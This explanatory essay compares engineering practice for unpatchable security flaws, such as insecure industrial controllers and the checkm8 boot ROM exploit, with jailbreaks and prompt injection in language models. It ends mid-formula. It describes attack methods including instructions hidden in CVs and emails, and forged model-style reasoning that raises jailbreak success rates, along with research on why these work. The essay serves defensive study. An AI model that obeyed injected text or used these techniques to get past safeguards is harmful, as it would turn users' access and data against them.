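# Security practice for components that cannot be patched, applied to language models

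## Flaws, patches, jailbreaks and the risk that remains

An unpatchable flaw is a known weakness that nobody can remove from a component while the component stays in service. Examples include industrial controllers that obey any command arriving over the network and computer chips with a fault in the silicon. Engineers can rarely switch such equipment off, so their established practice is to put substitute protections around the component, limit what can reach it, watch it for signs of trouble and accept the remaining risk.

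Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face a problem that looks similar. People can get past a model's safeguards (everything the developer uses to prevent misuse) by persuading or tricking the model, and no developer has found a way to stop this altogether. Some security agencies and AI companies have begun to adopt the engineers' practice. Judging whether it suits language models requires a few terms from each field.

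### Terms from security

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves and motors. Suppose one runs the pump that fills a tank in a food factory, and it carries out any correctly formatted command from any machine on its network without checking who sent it.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The weakness may lie in the system itself or in the procedures or controls around it. This definition comes from *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST on computers that monitor or control physical equipment. An *exploit* is a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. In this case, it is a short program that sends the pump a command to keep running after the tank is full.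 A *patch* is a change to the component, usually a software update, that removes the vulnerability. For the controller, it would be new firmware that requires proof of identity before carrying out a command.

Blocking an exploit leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. A network filter can recognise the short program and discard its traffic, but the check is still missing, and an attacker who writes a slightly different program may get through. The firmware update stops both programs and any others that rely on the same gap.

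A *threat model* states whom a defender expects to face, what those people can do and what they want. Stouffer and colleagues describe adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting, and include criminal groups, insiders and nation states. They also count accidents as threats, such as an operator typing 100 instead of 10. The factory's threat model might include a criminal gang that has broken into the office network and wants a ransom, but leave out a burglar with a wrench. Defenders need a threat model to judge whether a protection is useful, since a padlock on the controller's cabinet would stop the burglar but not the gang.

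*Risk* combines how likely a harmful event is with how much damage it would do. NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains once security measures are in place. In the tank example, the factory adds a firewall that lets only one engineering workstation send commands to the controller, which lowers the likelihood of an attack. It also fits a mechanical float valve that shuts off the inflow whatever the controller does, which lowers the damage.

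| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that an intruder overfills the tank | 10% | 1% |
| Cost if it happens | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per year (chance × cost) | $40,000 | $500 |

The residual risk is $500 a year, and the controller still accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. Stouffer and colleagues treat this as an ordinary outcome, since an organisation can mitigate some vulnerabilities but can only accept others and control them with countermeasures. Engineers use the term "compensating control" for a protection placed around a component because the proper fix is unavailable.

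The $500 is an average, though, and the factory will never lose exactly that amount. In most years it will lose nothing, in a bad year $50,000, and if the float valve sticks on the wrong day, $400,000. The likelihood is also by far the least certain input. Floods and earthquakes are well understood, as Stouffer and colleagues point out, whereas an adversarial threat depends on the adversary's resources and on attacks that nobody has yet seen. If someone finds a way to send commands through the one permitted workstation, the 1% may return to 10% overnight, even if nothing in the factory has changed.

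### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model takes a piece of text, the *prompt*, and computes which *token* (a word or fragment of a word) is likely to come next. Given "The capital of France is", it will most likely produce "Paris". The model adds a token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. In an application built on a model, the prompt usually combines the developer's standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, with the user's request. The software may also add relevant documents, web pages or emails. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens.

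David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection. For years attackers could type database commands into a field on a web page and have the database execute them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never treats the visitor's text as an instruction. A language model doesn't handle instructions and data separately; it only predicts the next token. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, likewise traces many of the security vulnerabilities in applications built on language models to this missing separation.

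Developers train a language model in two broad stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, gives the model its general abilities, including some that the developer would rather it lacked. Further training then steers the model with example answers and human comparisons of better and worse outputs. *Safety training* is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A safety-trained model will normally refuse to help someone break into a neighbour's wireless network, for example. But the training changes which answers are likely and does not reliably delete the underlying ability, which is why NIST describes attackers as trying to "recover or re-enable" capabilities that the training had curbed.

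Many developers add *classifiers*, smaller automated systems that check requests or outputs and block those they rate as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers used with Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company released to the public in June 2026. A request to build a chain of software exploits should trigger them, but a request to tidy up a web page should not. Because the classifiers sometimes block innocent requests and sometimes miss dangerous ones, Anthropic chose to block many requests that were probably innocent to miss fewer of the dangerous ones.

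An *agent* is software that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model selects and includes the results in the next prompt. The standard example is an email assistant whose user asks it to find the latest travel itinerary and forward the flight number to a partner. The assistant searches the mailbox, extracts the number and sends the message. An agent that goes wrong can produce bad text, as a chatbot can, but it can also move files, run code or send mail.

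These protections also depend on where the model runs. With a hosted model, users send prompts to the developer's computers, and the developer's classifiers screen what passes between the user and the model. With an *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 2, anyone can download and run the parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Llama 2 resists many harmful prompts even without a system prompt, because its safety training is in the parameters. However, anyone who has the parameters can train the model further to remove its refusals, which NIST lists as an established type of attack. The download also does not include the developer's classifiers.

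### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, with the user as the attacker. In a prominent case, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within days of its release. It led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government placed export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

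Anthropic judged the jailbreak minor because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is the right sort of evidence, because a jailbreak matters to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique, which a security engineer would call an exploit, more than 99% of the time.

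Breadth matters as much as novelty. Many jailbreaks are narrow: they unlock one specific behaviour and nothing more. A *universal jailbreak* is a reusable one that works across most harmful requests in a domain. If a certain way of phrasing things gets a model to explain one particular software flaw, it is narrow. If the same phrasing works whichever flaw, target or attack tool the user asks about, it is universal, and the attacker no longer has to start afresh with each request. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. (NIST keeps a separate word, *transferable*, for an attack that works on models other than the one its inventor tried it on.)

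In *prompt injection*, a third party turns a model against its user or operator by hiding instructions in material the model processes. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply because the line arrives in the same stream of tokens as the recruiter's instructions. The stakes are higher with an agent. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term in 2022, gives a hypothetical example in his collected posts, *Prompt injection* (2025). A stranger sends the owner of an email assistant a message telling the assistant to look up the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger, and the owner does nothing except receive it.

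Three questions separate the two problems.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The user | A third party who wrote something the model processes |
| Who suffers the harm? | Mostly people outside the conversation, such as the victim of a cyberattack | Mostly the user, or the organisation running the application |
| What does the attacker gain? | Help or information that the safeguards should have blocked | Use of whatever access the user or operator gave the model |

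Jailbreaking and prompt injection differ most in what the attacker wants. A jailbreaker wants the model's own abilities, so the danger grows as models become more capable. Someone who injects a prompt wants the victim's privileges, which can be exploited even through an ordinary model. David C suggests assuming that the worst outcome is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. In March 2024, Willison thought prompt injection was by far the more serious of the two, because the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot and he knew of no real crime that had depended on one. That ranking is harder to defend now that Anthropic rates the model underlying Fable 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A universal jailbreak of such a model would be very valuable to a criminal.

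The distinction also determines which protections can help. A jailbreaker is a customer, so the developer can act against them directly, and NIST's countermeasures include identity checks, logging and bans. These don't work against the sender of a malicious email, who may have no account with the developer. Limits on what an agent can reach are more useful against malicious emails than against jailbreaks. An assistant that cannot send mail cannot email the sales figures to an attacker, but the same limit does not stop a jailbreaker who only wants to read the answer on the screen. Willison warns that a filter trained to detect jailbreaks may miss an email's request to forward the sales figures, which would be legitimate if the mailbox's owner had made it.

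People use these terms less consistently than the table does. NIST classes some attacks by users as "direct" prompt injection and calls the third-party kind "indirect". Willison uses the term when an application has combined trusted and untrusted text, so it covers a user who makes a translation app talk like a pirate, even though no third party is involved. Reserving the term for third-party attacks excludes that case, but it separates two problems with different attackers and victims. The techniques also overlap, since an injected instruction may use a jailbreak to get past the model's safety training.

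An accident can trigger a real vulnerability without any attacker. A developer built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions by looking up passages in the documentation for a piece of Willison's software. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The closest match in the documentation was a set of release notes containing a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be one. Stouffer and colleagues would put this in the same category as the operator who typed 100 instead of 10.

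Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If language models remain susceptible to these attacks, can the people responsible for them handle the weakness as a factory engineer handles a controller that nobody will ever fix?

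## What makes a flaw impossible to patch

Engineers call a flaw unpatchable when nobody can remove it while the component stays in service. The obstacle may be cost, as with a factory's pump controller that doesn't check who sent each command, even though its maker could write firmware that does. The iPhone X has a flaw that no amount of money would repair, because it is in code on the chip that no update can reach.

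The definition covers only known flaws, because nobody can design protections around a weakness they have not found. It also requires that the component stay in service, because replacing it would fix almost any flaw. "Unpatchable" therefore describes a flaw in a particular phone or controller, and the next model may not have it.

### Four causes

Some code cannot be changed after it leaves the factory. The first instructions an iPhone runs when it powers on are in read-only memory inside the chip so that nobody can tamper with them, which also means that Apple cannot correct them.

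Other weaknesses belong to a design or a protocol, the agreed format in which devices exchange messages. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, gives a sender no way to prove its identity. A controller that implements Modbus perfectly still has this weakness, so there is no programming mistake to correct. *Securing The Forgotten Link* (Kaniewski, Lohmiller and colleagues, 2025), a study of protections for old industrial devices, notes that secure versions of Modbus and similar protocols exist. Adopting one would mean replacing equipment, halting production and paying for new certification. The machines that send commands would also have to change, since a controller that requires proof of identity will reject commands from a workstation that cannot supply it.

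Hardware can also have a weakness in its physical behaviour. In Rowhammer, for example, reading one row of memory cells repeatedly and rapidly can change the data in neighbouring rows. Software can sometimes avoid the conditions that trigger such a fault, but it cannot change the physical layout of the cells.

Finally, an owner may be unable to apply an existing fix. Owners of industrial equipment often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, test the patch and sometimes have the system revalidated, according to Stouffer and colleagues. Many also run operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches. Declining a patch can even be safer, because an update that removes a vulnerability may also stop a control program from working properly. These problems can persist for years, since industrial equipment typically stays in use for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office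 computers.

| Cause | Example | Can anyone cure a unit already in use? | What ends the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in read-only memory | The iPhone's start-up code | No | Replacing the device |
| Weakness in a design or protocol | Modbus | In principle, if the equipment it communicates with changes too | Moving the installation to a secure protocol |
| Physical property of hardware | Rowhammer | No, though software can sometimes avoid the trigger | Hardware with a different physical design |
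| A fix the owner cannot apply | A plant that cannot stop | Yes | An outage, money or a willing vendor |

Only faults in read-only code and in the hardware itself are strictly permanent. The other two kinds are expensive to fix, and they can last longer than permanent faults because they can carry over to new equipment. Replacing an iPhone X with a recent model removes the phone's flaw. But a factory that replaces an old Modbus controller may get the same weakness again, because the new controller has to work with the rest of the old equipment. Forescout, a security company, suggests this need for compatibility as one reason that insecure designs persist.

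### Controllers that obey any well-formed command

For much of the twentieth century, engineers designed industrial control systems to be safe and reliable and gave little thought to attackers. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes how, as a result, anyone on the network can send a valid Modbus message that switches off a cooling pump, and the controller will obey "without question". This mattered less when the equipment was isolated and only the plant's staff could send it messages. Companies then connected it to office networks and the internet without changing the protocol, so outsiders could send it messages too.

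Outsiders could reach some systems even without an internet connection. In 2000, a man used a radio transmitter to break into the sewage controls of an Australian local government that had turned him down for a job, reportedly as many as 46 times. Stouffer and colleagues estimate that this released about 264,000 gallons (a million litres) of raw sewage into nearby rivers and parks.

The phrase "insecure by design" comes from Project Basecamp, a study of industrial controllers. About a decade later, in June 2022, Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, the largest investigation of the problem, with 56 vulnerabilities in products from ten vendors. CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued accompanying advisories. When Forescout closed the project a year later, the count had risen to 61 vulnerabilities and 13 vendors. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*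 (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) gives the fullest account of the method and reports 53 weaknesses in 45 product families.

The researchers chose products that were common among Forescout's customers. For each one, they read the manuals, recorded its network traffic and, where the protocol was unpublished, took the software apart to see how it handled messages. They then asked whether the protocol checked identities, whether it protected data from interception and alteration, and whether someone could use it to knock the device offline. A second person checked every finding.

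Every product had at least one trivial vulnerability. More than a third of the weaknesses exposed passwords or other credentials, and nine of Forescout's original 56 came from protocols with no authentication. Many of the products accepted new programs as readily as commands. None of the systems examined could verify a digital signature on the control program an engineer loads, and 78% had no signature check on firmware. An attacker who learned how engineers load a program could often load a different one. On 17% of the devices, a physical switch separated running mode from programming mode, but an attacker could still wait until the switch was set to programming for legitimate maintenance.

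Keeping a protocol secret gives little protection. Forescout's researchers needed between a day and two person-weeks to work out a single proprietary protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system that used several.

Some of these flaws can be patched. A vendor can remove a password written into the firmware by issuing new firmware, and most of the products accept updates over an ordinary network cable. Missing authentication is harder to fix, because a complete fix requires vendors to change both firmware and protocols, and owners to install the changes. Forescout expects that to take "a very long time". In the meantime, it advises owners to isolate control networks, accept connections only from named engineering workstations, and limit the damage an attack could do.

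Certification did not help buyers much, since 74% of the products had some form of it. Wetzels and colleagues attribute this partly to tests that confirm a security feature exists without checking whether it works. An evaluator may see a login screen on the engineering software and record that the product has authentication. But if only that software checks the password, anyone can avoid the check by sending commands directly to the controller.

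Vendors also disputed what counted as a flaw. The researchers could not agree with vendors on 10 to 15 issues, most of them involving two vendors. Yokogawa, for example, refused to assign a public vulnerability number to unsigned firmware in one of its controllers. Another vendor delayed disclosure for months because it had no patch ready. Vendors usually argue that announcing a vulnerability without a patch increases the risk. Wetzels and colleagues reply that the vulnerability is in the owners' networks whether or not anyone announces it. If a vendor waits for a patch before disclosing a flaw that will never have one, the owners never find out about it.

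Claroty's *The Importance of Compensating Controls in Cybersecurity* disputes the idea that OT:ICEFALL shows a decade without progress. Claroty, which sells security products for industrial equipment, says that reported flaws are rising mostly because more people are looking for them. That is a fair objection to claims about a trend, because Wetzels and colleagues examined products at one time and had no comparable earlier sample, but it does not affect their finding that insecure designs are common in equipment now in use. Newer devices are better because manufacturers are beginning to build security in, according to *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025), which scanned the internet for 15 industrial protocols. But owners will depend on older equipment for the near future, and many leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for years.

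### checkm8

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. These chips are in every iPhone from the 4S to the X, as well as some iPads, watches and other devices. The flaw is in the *boot ROM*, the read-only code that runs first when the device powers on. The boot ROM checks that the next program comes from Apple before running it. The rest of the start-up process depends on that check, which anyone who takes over the boot ROM can skip.

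Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), an analysis that the security firm published the same day, explains what this allows. Someone holding the phone can run their own code on it, start a modified operating system and decrypt some of Apple's firmware. (Phone users already used "jailbreak" for removing Apple's restrictions, long before anyone applied the word to language models.)

The exploit also has limits, which Hatleback, Dormann and Manion describe in a note for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure. The attacker must have the device, connect it to a computer and put it into a recovery mode called DFU, so checkm8 doesn't work over the internet. Restarting the device undoes any changes the attack made to its software. Without the owner's passcode or fingerprint, the attacker cannot read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate processor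 that manages the encryption keys.

Apple had planned for the last of these limits. In 2013 Trail of Bits used an earlier boot ROM exploit to try passcodes one after another. Apple later moved the keys into the Secure Enclave, which imposes a delay after wrong guesses, and Apple's threat model included another boot ROM exploit. The company had this compensating control in place before anyone outside it knew of the flaw. The oldest affected iPhones, the 4S, 5 and 5c, lack this protection because they predate the Secure Enclave.

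Hatleback and colleagues knew of no practical fix for the flaw that checkm8 exploits, and said that only replacing the device guarantees immunity. Yet they gave the flaw a base severity score of 5.6 out of 10, which is moderate for one that lets an attacker run any code. Apple kept selling the iPhone 8, which has the flaw. This was probably reasonable for most owners, because few would ever face an attacker who had both their phone and the skill to use checkm8. But Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy a phone with a newer chip, because they are more likely to have a phone seized.

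Apple could still change the software around the fault. In iOS 14, released in 2020, it stopped the Secure Enclave on some affected devices from decrypting user data if the device had started in DFU mode. The developers of checkra1n, a tool based on checkm8, had no way around this until a separate flaw in the Secure Enclave let them switch the protection off on two of the chips. A compensating control can have its own vulnerabilities, and in this case the same people were looking for flaws in both the component and the control.

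The same flaw was more worrying in the T2, a security chip in Macs from 2018 to 2020. Apple based the T2 on the A10, and ironPeak, a Belgian security consultancy, warned that the chip had inherited the flaw. According to 9to5Mac, an attacker could try to guess the password that encrypts the disk or alter the operating system, so an unattended Mac was no longer safe even when switched off. 9to5Mac still rated the risk to ordinary users as very low, because the attacker needed physical access.

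Trail of Bits had recommended phones with the A12 chip or later. That advice held until June 2026, when Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) described a different boot ROM exploit for the A12 and A13. This exploit also requires physical access, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* that it does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave. The phones had carried the flaw since Apple made them, but for years their owners had no reason to take precautions against it.

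This newer flaw also has two causes. The chip's USB circuit can write data to the wrong part of memory, which is a hardware fault, and the A12 and A13 lack the protections that other chips have against it. Paganini (2026) explains in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* that the start-up code on the older A11 corrects for the fault, and that a different memory setting makes it harmless on the A14 and later. Apple could probably have dealt with the A12's circuit in software if the relevant code had not been read-only.

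### Two borderline cases

Suppose an update exists for a factory's controller, but installing it means stopping the plant. If an outage is already scheduled, the flaw is unpatched but can still be patched. Stouffer and colleagues recommend installing updates during planned outages and using compensating controls until then. If the controller will be retired before any outage takes place, the flaw is unpatchable in practice.

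Compensating controls may determine whether the owner ever schedules the outage needed to install the update. Suppose stopping the plant costs $100,000 and the controller has 12 years left. Without protections, the expected loss from an overfilled tank was $40,000 a year, or $480,000 over 12 years, so stopping the plant to install the update would pay for itself. The firewall and float valve cut the expected loss to $500 a year, or $6,000 in total. Even if someone defeated the firewall and the annual chance of an attack returned to 10%, the valve would keep the total to $60,000. Both totals are less than the cost of stopping the plant, so the owner has a good reason never to install the update, and the flaw becomes permanent.

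Software past its end of support is different because its code can still change. Usually only the maker has the source code and the means to distribute an official update, so the owner can't patch a flaw, though the maker may later decide to. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in 2014 but released a patch for it in 2017, when the WannaCry worm was spreading. Owners can't count on such exceptions. Researchers and attackers also keep finding flaws in old software, so owners have to protect against a growing list, and governments sometimes order their agencies to remove unsupported devices.

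### When a permanent flaw is manageable

Owners have been able to tolerate checkm8 and controllers that accept commands from anyone because four conditions mostly held. The fault was known and bounded, the component had a fixed interface, its normal behaviour was predictable, and its owner controlled the surroundings.

A fault is bounded if someone can write down what triggers it and what an attacker gains. For example, checkm8 lets an attacker with a cable and a device in DFU mode control the main processor until the next restart, but it doesn't give them the keys in the Secure Enclave. Industrial owners often lack such a description. Wetzels and colleagues found that 13 vendors use ProConOS, software that runs control programs, or its associated protocols. Earlier vulnerability records for ProConOS named only one of those vendors, Phoenix Contact, and someone later reported one of the same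 flaws in a Yokogawa controller as new. Owners of the other vendors' products had probably never heard of the flaw.

When a component's interface is fixed, a defender can check commands before they reach it. A Modbus command consists of little more than a function number, an address and a value, so a device in front of the controller can compare each command with a short list of permitted ones. The list doesn't have to account for new kinds of command, because the controller will not acquire any. Kaniewski and colleagues describe security gateways that sit between an old device and the network and add the authentication and encryption the device lacks. The connection between gateway and device remains unprotected, but an attacker who could once have used any machine on the network now has to reach that one cable, which the owner can lock in a cabinet.

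Predictable behaviour makes an intruder easier to notice. Stouffer and colleagues advise owners to set alarms against a baseline of normal traffic, which is practical when a controller exchanges much the same messages with the same machines every day. Many old devices number their network packets in sequence, so a packet with an unexpected number may come from something else on the line. Kaniewski and colleagues also consider measuring how quickly a device replies, since an intruder's equipment adds a delay. That works less well where response times naturally vary, because a threshold strict enough to catch the intruder also produces false alarms.

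Control over the surroundings lets an owner use the other three. A factory can lock the cabinet, seal the cable and decide which computers share the network. Many owners don't use this control. Wetzels and colleagues found nearly 3,000 Honeywell Saia Burgess controllers and about 2,000 devices from Omron and Phoenix Contact reachable from the internet, although none of this equipment is supposed to be. Control can also pass to someone else. The owner of an iPhone X can keep it away from strangers' computers until a thief or a border officer takes it. After that, only the passcode and the Secure Enclave protect the data.

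## Whether jailbreak susceptibility is a permanent flaw

The claim that nobody can patch jailbreaks has three versions. One is that a developer cannot stop a particular jailbreak, such as the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. Another is that new jailbreaks will keep appearing however many the developer stops. The strongest is that nobody could ever build a language model that is not susceptible to jailbreaks.

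Developers can usually stop a particular jailbreak. Anthropic did so for Fable 5 with a new classifier, and a CERT/CC vulnerability note lists a ChatGPT jailbreak as mitigated, much as it would a software bug. Fixes can be fast. In July 2025 CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, found a way to take over the computer systems that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The attack was not a pure jailbreak, since it combined prompt injection with two ordinary software vulnerabilities. Other fixes have taken much longer. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) points out that one short phrase overrode the system prompts of OpenAI's models for 22 months.

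New jailbreaks have so far kept appearing even as companies fix individual ones. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers still find universal ones in the most advanced models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the security blog Penligent, OpenAI blocked the specific jailbreaks that British government testers had found in GPT-5.6 before its launch, but the testers expected to find more like them.

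Whether the class must persist is a separate matter. The case that it must rests on four premises:

1. A language model enforces no boundary between instructions and data.
2. It infers who is speaking from the style of the text more than from its source.
3. Safety training makes bad behaviour less likely but not impossible.
4. Published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them.

### No boundary between instructions and data

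David C's comparison with SQL injection shows what a real boundary looks like. If a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever surname a visitor types into a database command, a visitor who types a surname followed by a second command may get the database to run both. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a blank where the surname belongs and supplies the surname separately, as a value to compare with the records. If a visitor types a command, the database just searches for a customer with that text as a surname, however the command is worded, so no filter has to recognise the attack.

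A language model has no separate input for text that must be treated only as data. Software can put markers around a job applicant's CV, but the model processes the markers and the CV in the same next-token calculation. Training can teach the model to give less weight to instructions inside the markers, but nothing guarantees that it will ignore them.

David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The email assistant is one, because it can read the sales figures and the stranger who writes to it cannot. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" whose confusion nobody can fully remove. He advises reducing the likelihood and damage of an attack.

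Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a proof. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. The word "forward" gets the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues ask how well anyone could tell from such numbers alone whether a piece of text was trusted. If the two sources are equally common, even the best possible guesser has an error rate of

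½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of numbers are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the guesser is wrong 1% of the time, and only at exactly 1 is it never wrong.

They want decisions such as refusing a request or using a tool to depend on what untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it. They argue that untrusted text feeds into the same calculation that produces those decisions. Training covers a finite number of examples, while the same request can take endless forms, so training alone cannot guarantee this security property.

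This is a weaker result than "impossibility" suggests. The overlap between trusted and untrusted text is obvious for single words. But by the time a model decides what to do, it has combined each word with its position and surroundings, and Pant and colleagues only assume that the overlap remains at that stage. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that an attack will succeed. Testing cannot guarantee the behaviour of any large program either, and plenty of programs are secure enough to use. The theorem shows that one family of designs cannot be perfectly secure, but it does not establish how often attacks on them will work.

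### Judging the speaker by style

Researchers can measure whether trusted and untrusted text overlap inside real models. Chat software marks each part of a prompt with a *role tag*, identifying it as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the output of a tool, the model's own reasoning or its answer. The provider's software adds these tags and normally disables any that a user types. A command hidden in a web page arrives tagged as tool output, so it should carry no authority.

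In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why such commands often work anyway. They wrapped identical copies of neutral web passages in each of the five tags and recorded the model's internal numbers as it processed each token. They then trained a simple statistical model, a *probe*, to predict from those numbers which tag surrounded the token. Since the wording was the same in every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

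Next they applied the probe to a gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The conversation included the model's written reasoning, and they changed only the tags.

| Tags on the conversation | Average probability the probe gave that the reasoning was tagged as reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything tagged as the user's message | 85% |

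The tags made almost no difference. Text that sounded like the model's reasoning had the same internal effect as text tagged as reasoning. Likewise, in four open-weight models, the probes still gave a 76–88% probability that users' messages came from a user when those messages were tagged as tool output.

Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, written in the style of the target model, to 313 harmful requests and tested them on six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family. The plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the forged reasoning, the average success rate rose to about 60%. It was 17–52% for the GPT-5 models and more than 80% for the others. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

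The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When another model reworded them to remove the characteristic phrasing but keep the argument, their success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probes could also predict which attacks would work before the model produced any tokens. Among 626 attempts, the forgeries that the probe scored as least like reasoning succeeded 9% of the time, and those it scored as most like reasoning succeeded 90% of the time. In 1,000 ordinary prompt injections against an agent, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the hidden command registered more strongly as a user's message.

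The rewording test is the best evidence that style causes the failure, because it changed the phrasing but kept the argument. It doesn't prove that role confusion is the only cause, since removing the phrasing may also have made the text less persuasive in other ways. The probes covered only open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether probes would find the same thing in the GPT-5 models.

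Ye and colleagues report in a June 2026 follow-up, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think the models reject reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which would still be a judgement about style. If they are right, developers have patched one exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability. The follow-up also cites a May 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 still failed 11% and 25% of the time against a set of automated injection attacks.

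The same experiments also give some reason for optimism. On neutral text, the probes distinguished user tags from answer tags well in every model tested. The models therefore contain information about who is speaking, but style outweighs it. Better training might give the tags more weight, and nothing in the study rules this out.

### Designs that enforce a boundary

Other researchers want to change the design instead. Pant and colleagues name three kinds of system that their theorem does not cover, and the email assistant can illustrate each.

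- *Separate encoders.* One network processes the user's instructions and another processes the emails, and they exchange information only through a narrow interface. The network that processes the emails might be able to pass on a flight number and nothing else.
- *Typed attention.* Attention is the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. A fixed rule would stop tokens from an email from feeding into the calculation that selects an action.
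- *An external policy engine.* An ordinary program outside the model approves or rejects each action. The model might propose sending the sales figures to a stranger, but the program allows mail only to addresses the user has named.

Developers can build an external policy engine around an existing model, but separate encoders and typed attention require a new kind of model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still treats separation as an open research direction. It also describes attempts to train models to respect labels such as "untrusted document", though it is difficult to keep the labels from being "merely decorative".

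A strict boundary between instructions and data doesn't limit what a database can usefully do, because a surname is never a legitimate command. It would limit an assistant, because a user may well tell it to read the landlord's email and follow the instructions in it. The system then has to let an email direct its actions, and someone has to decide how far that permission extends.

Separation also does much less against jailbreaks than against prompt injection, because a jailbreaker's harmful request arrives through the proper channel, correctly tagged as an instruction. (Forged reasoning is an exception, since the user is impersonating the model.) The developer wants the model to refuse some instructions because of what they mean. A database can enforce an exact rule like "never execute this value", but nobody has an exact rule for "never help with anything harmful". Williams-King and colleagues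 face this problem in recommending mathematical guarantees for AI systems, because the guarantees people want depend on things like human intentions, which are difficult to formalise.

The history of software suggests that a better design can end a class of flaws, though slowly. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and for decades attackers have supplied data that the machine then runs as a program. Pant and colleagues count roughly 30 years of partial defences, including a chip feature from 2003 that blocks the machine from running anything in memory marked as data. Languages such as Rust and Go prevent most memory errors by design. Yet Williams-King and colleagues report that they still account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, because programmers continue to make them in older languages such as C. SQL injection followed a similar course. According to David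 C, it was discovered in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare. If someone invented a language model with a secure boundary, the old kind would probably remain in use for years.

### Rare behaviour and the prompts that bring it out

Williams-King and colleagues compare adding safety training after pre-training to the history of internet routing, whose designers did not plan for hostile participants and whose later protections left gaps. There are always more possible inputs than the training can cover. In one of their examples, a small OpenAI model refused to say how to cut down a stop sign but did not refuse the same question in an encoded form. (Its answer was mostly gibberish.)

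Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect such gaps. They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

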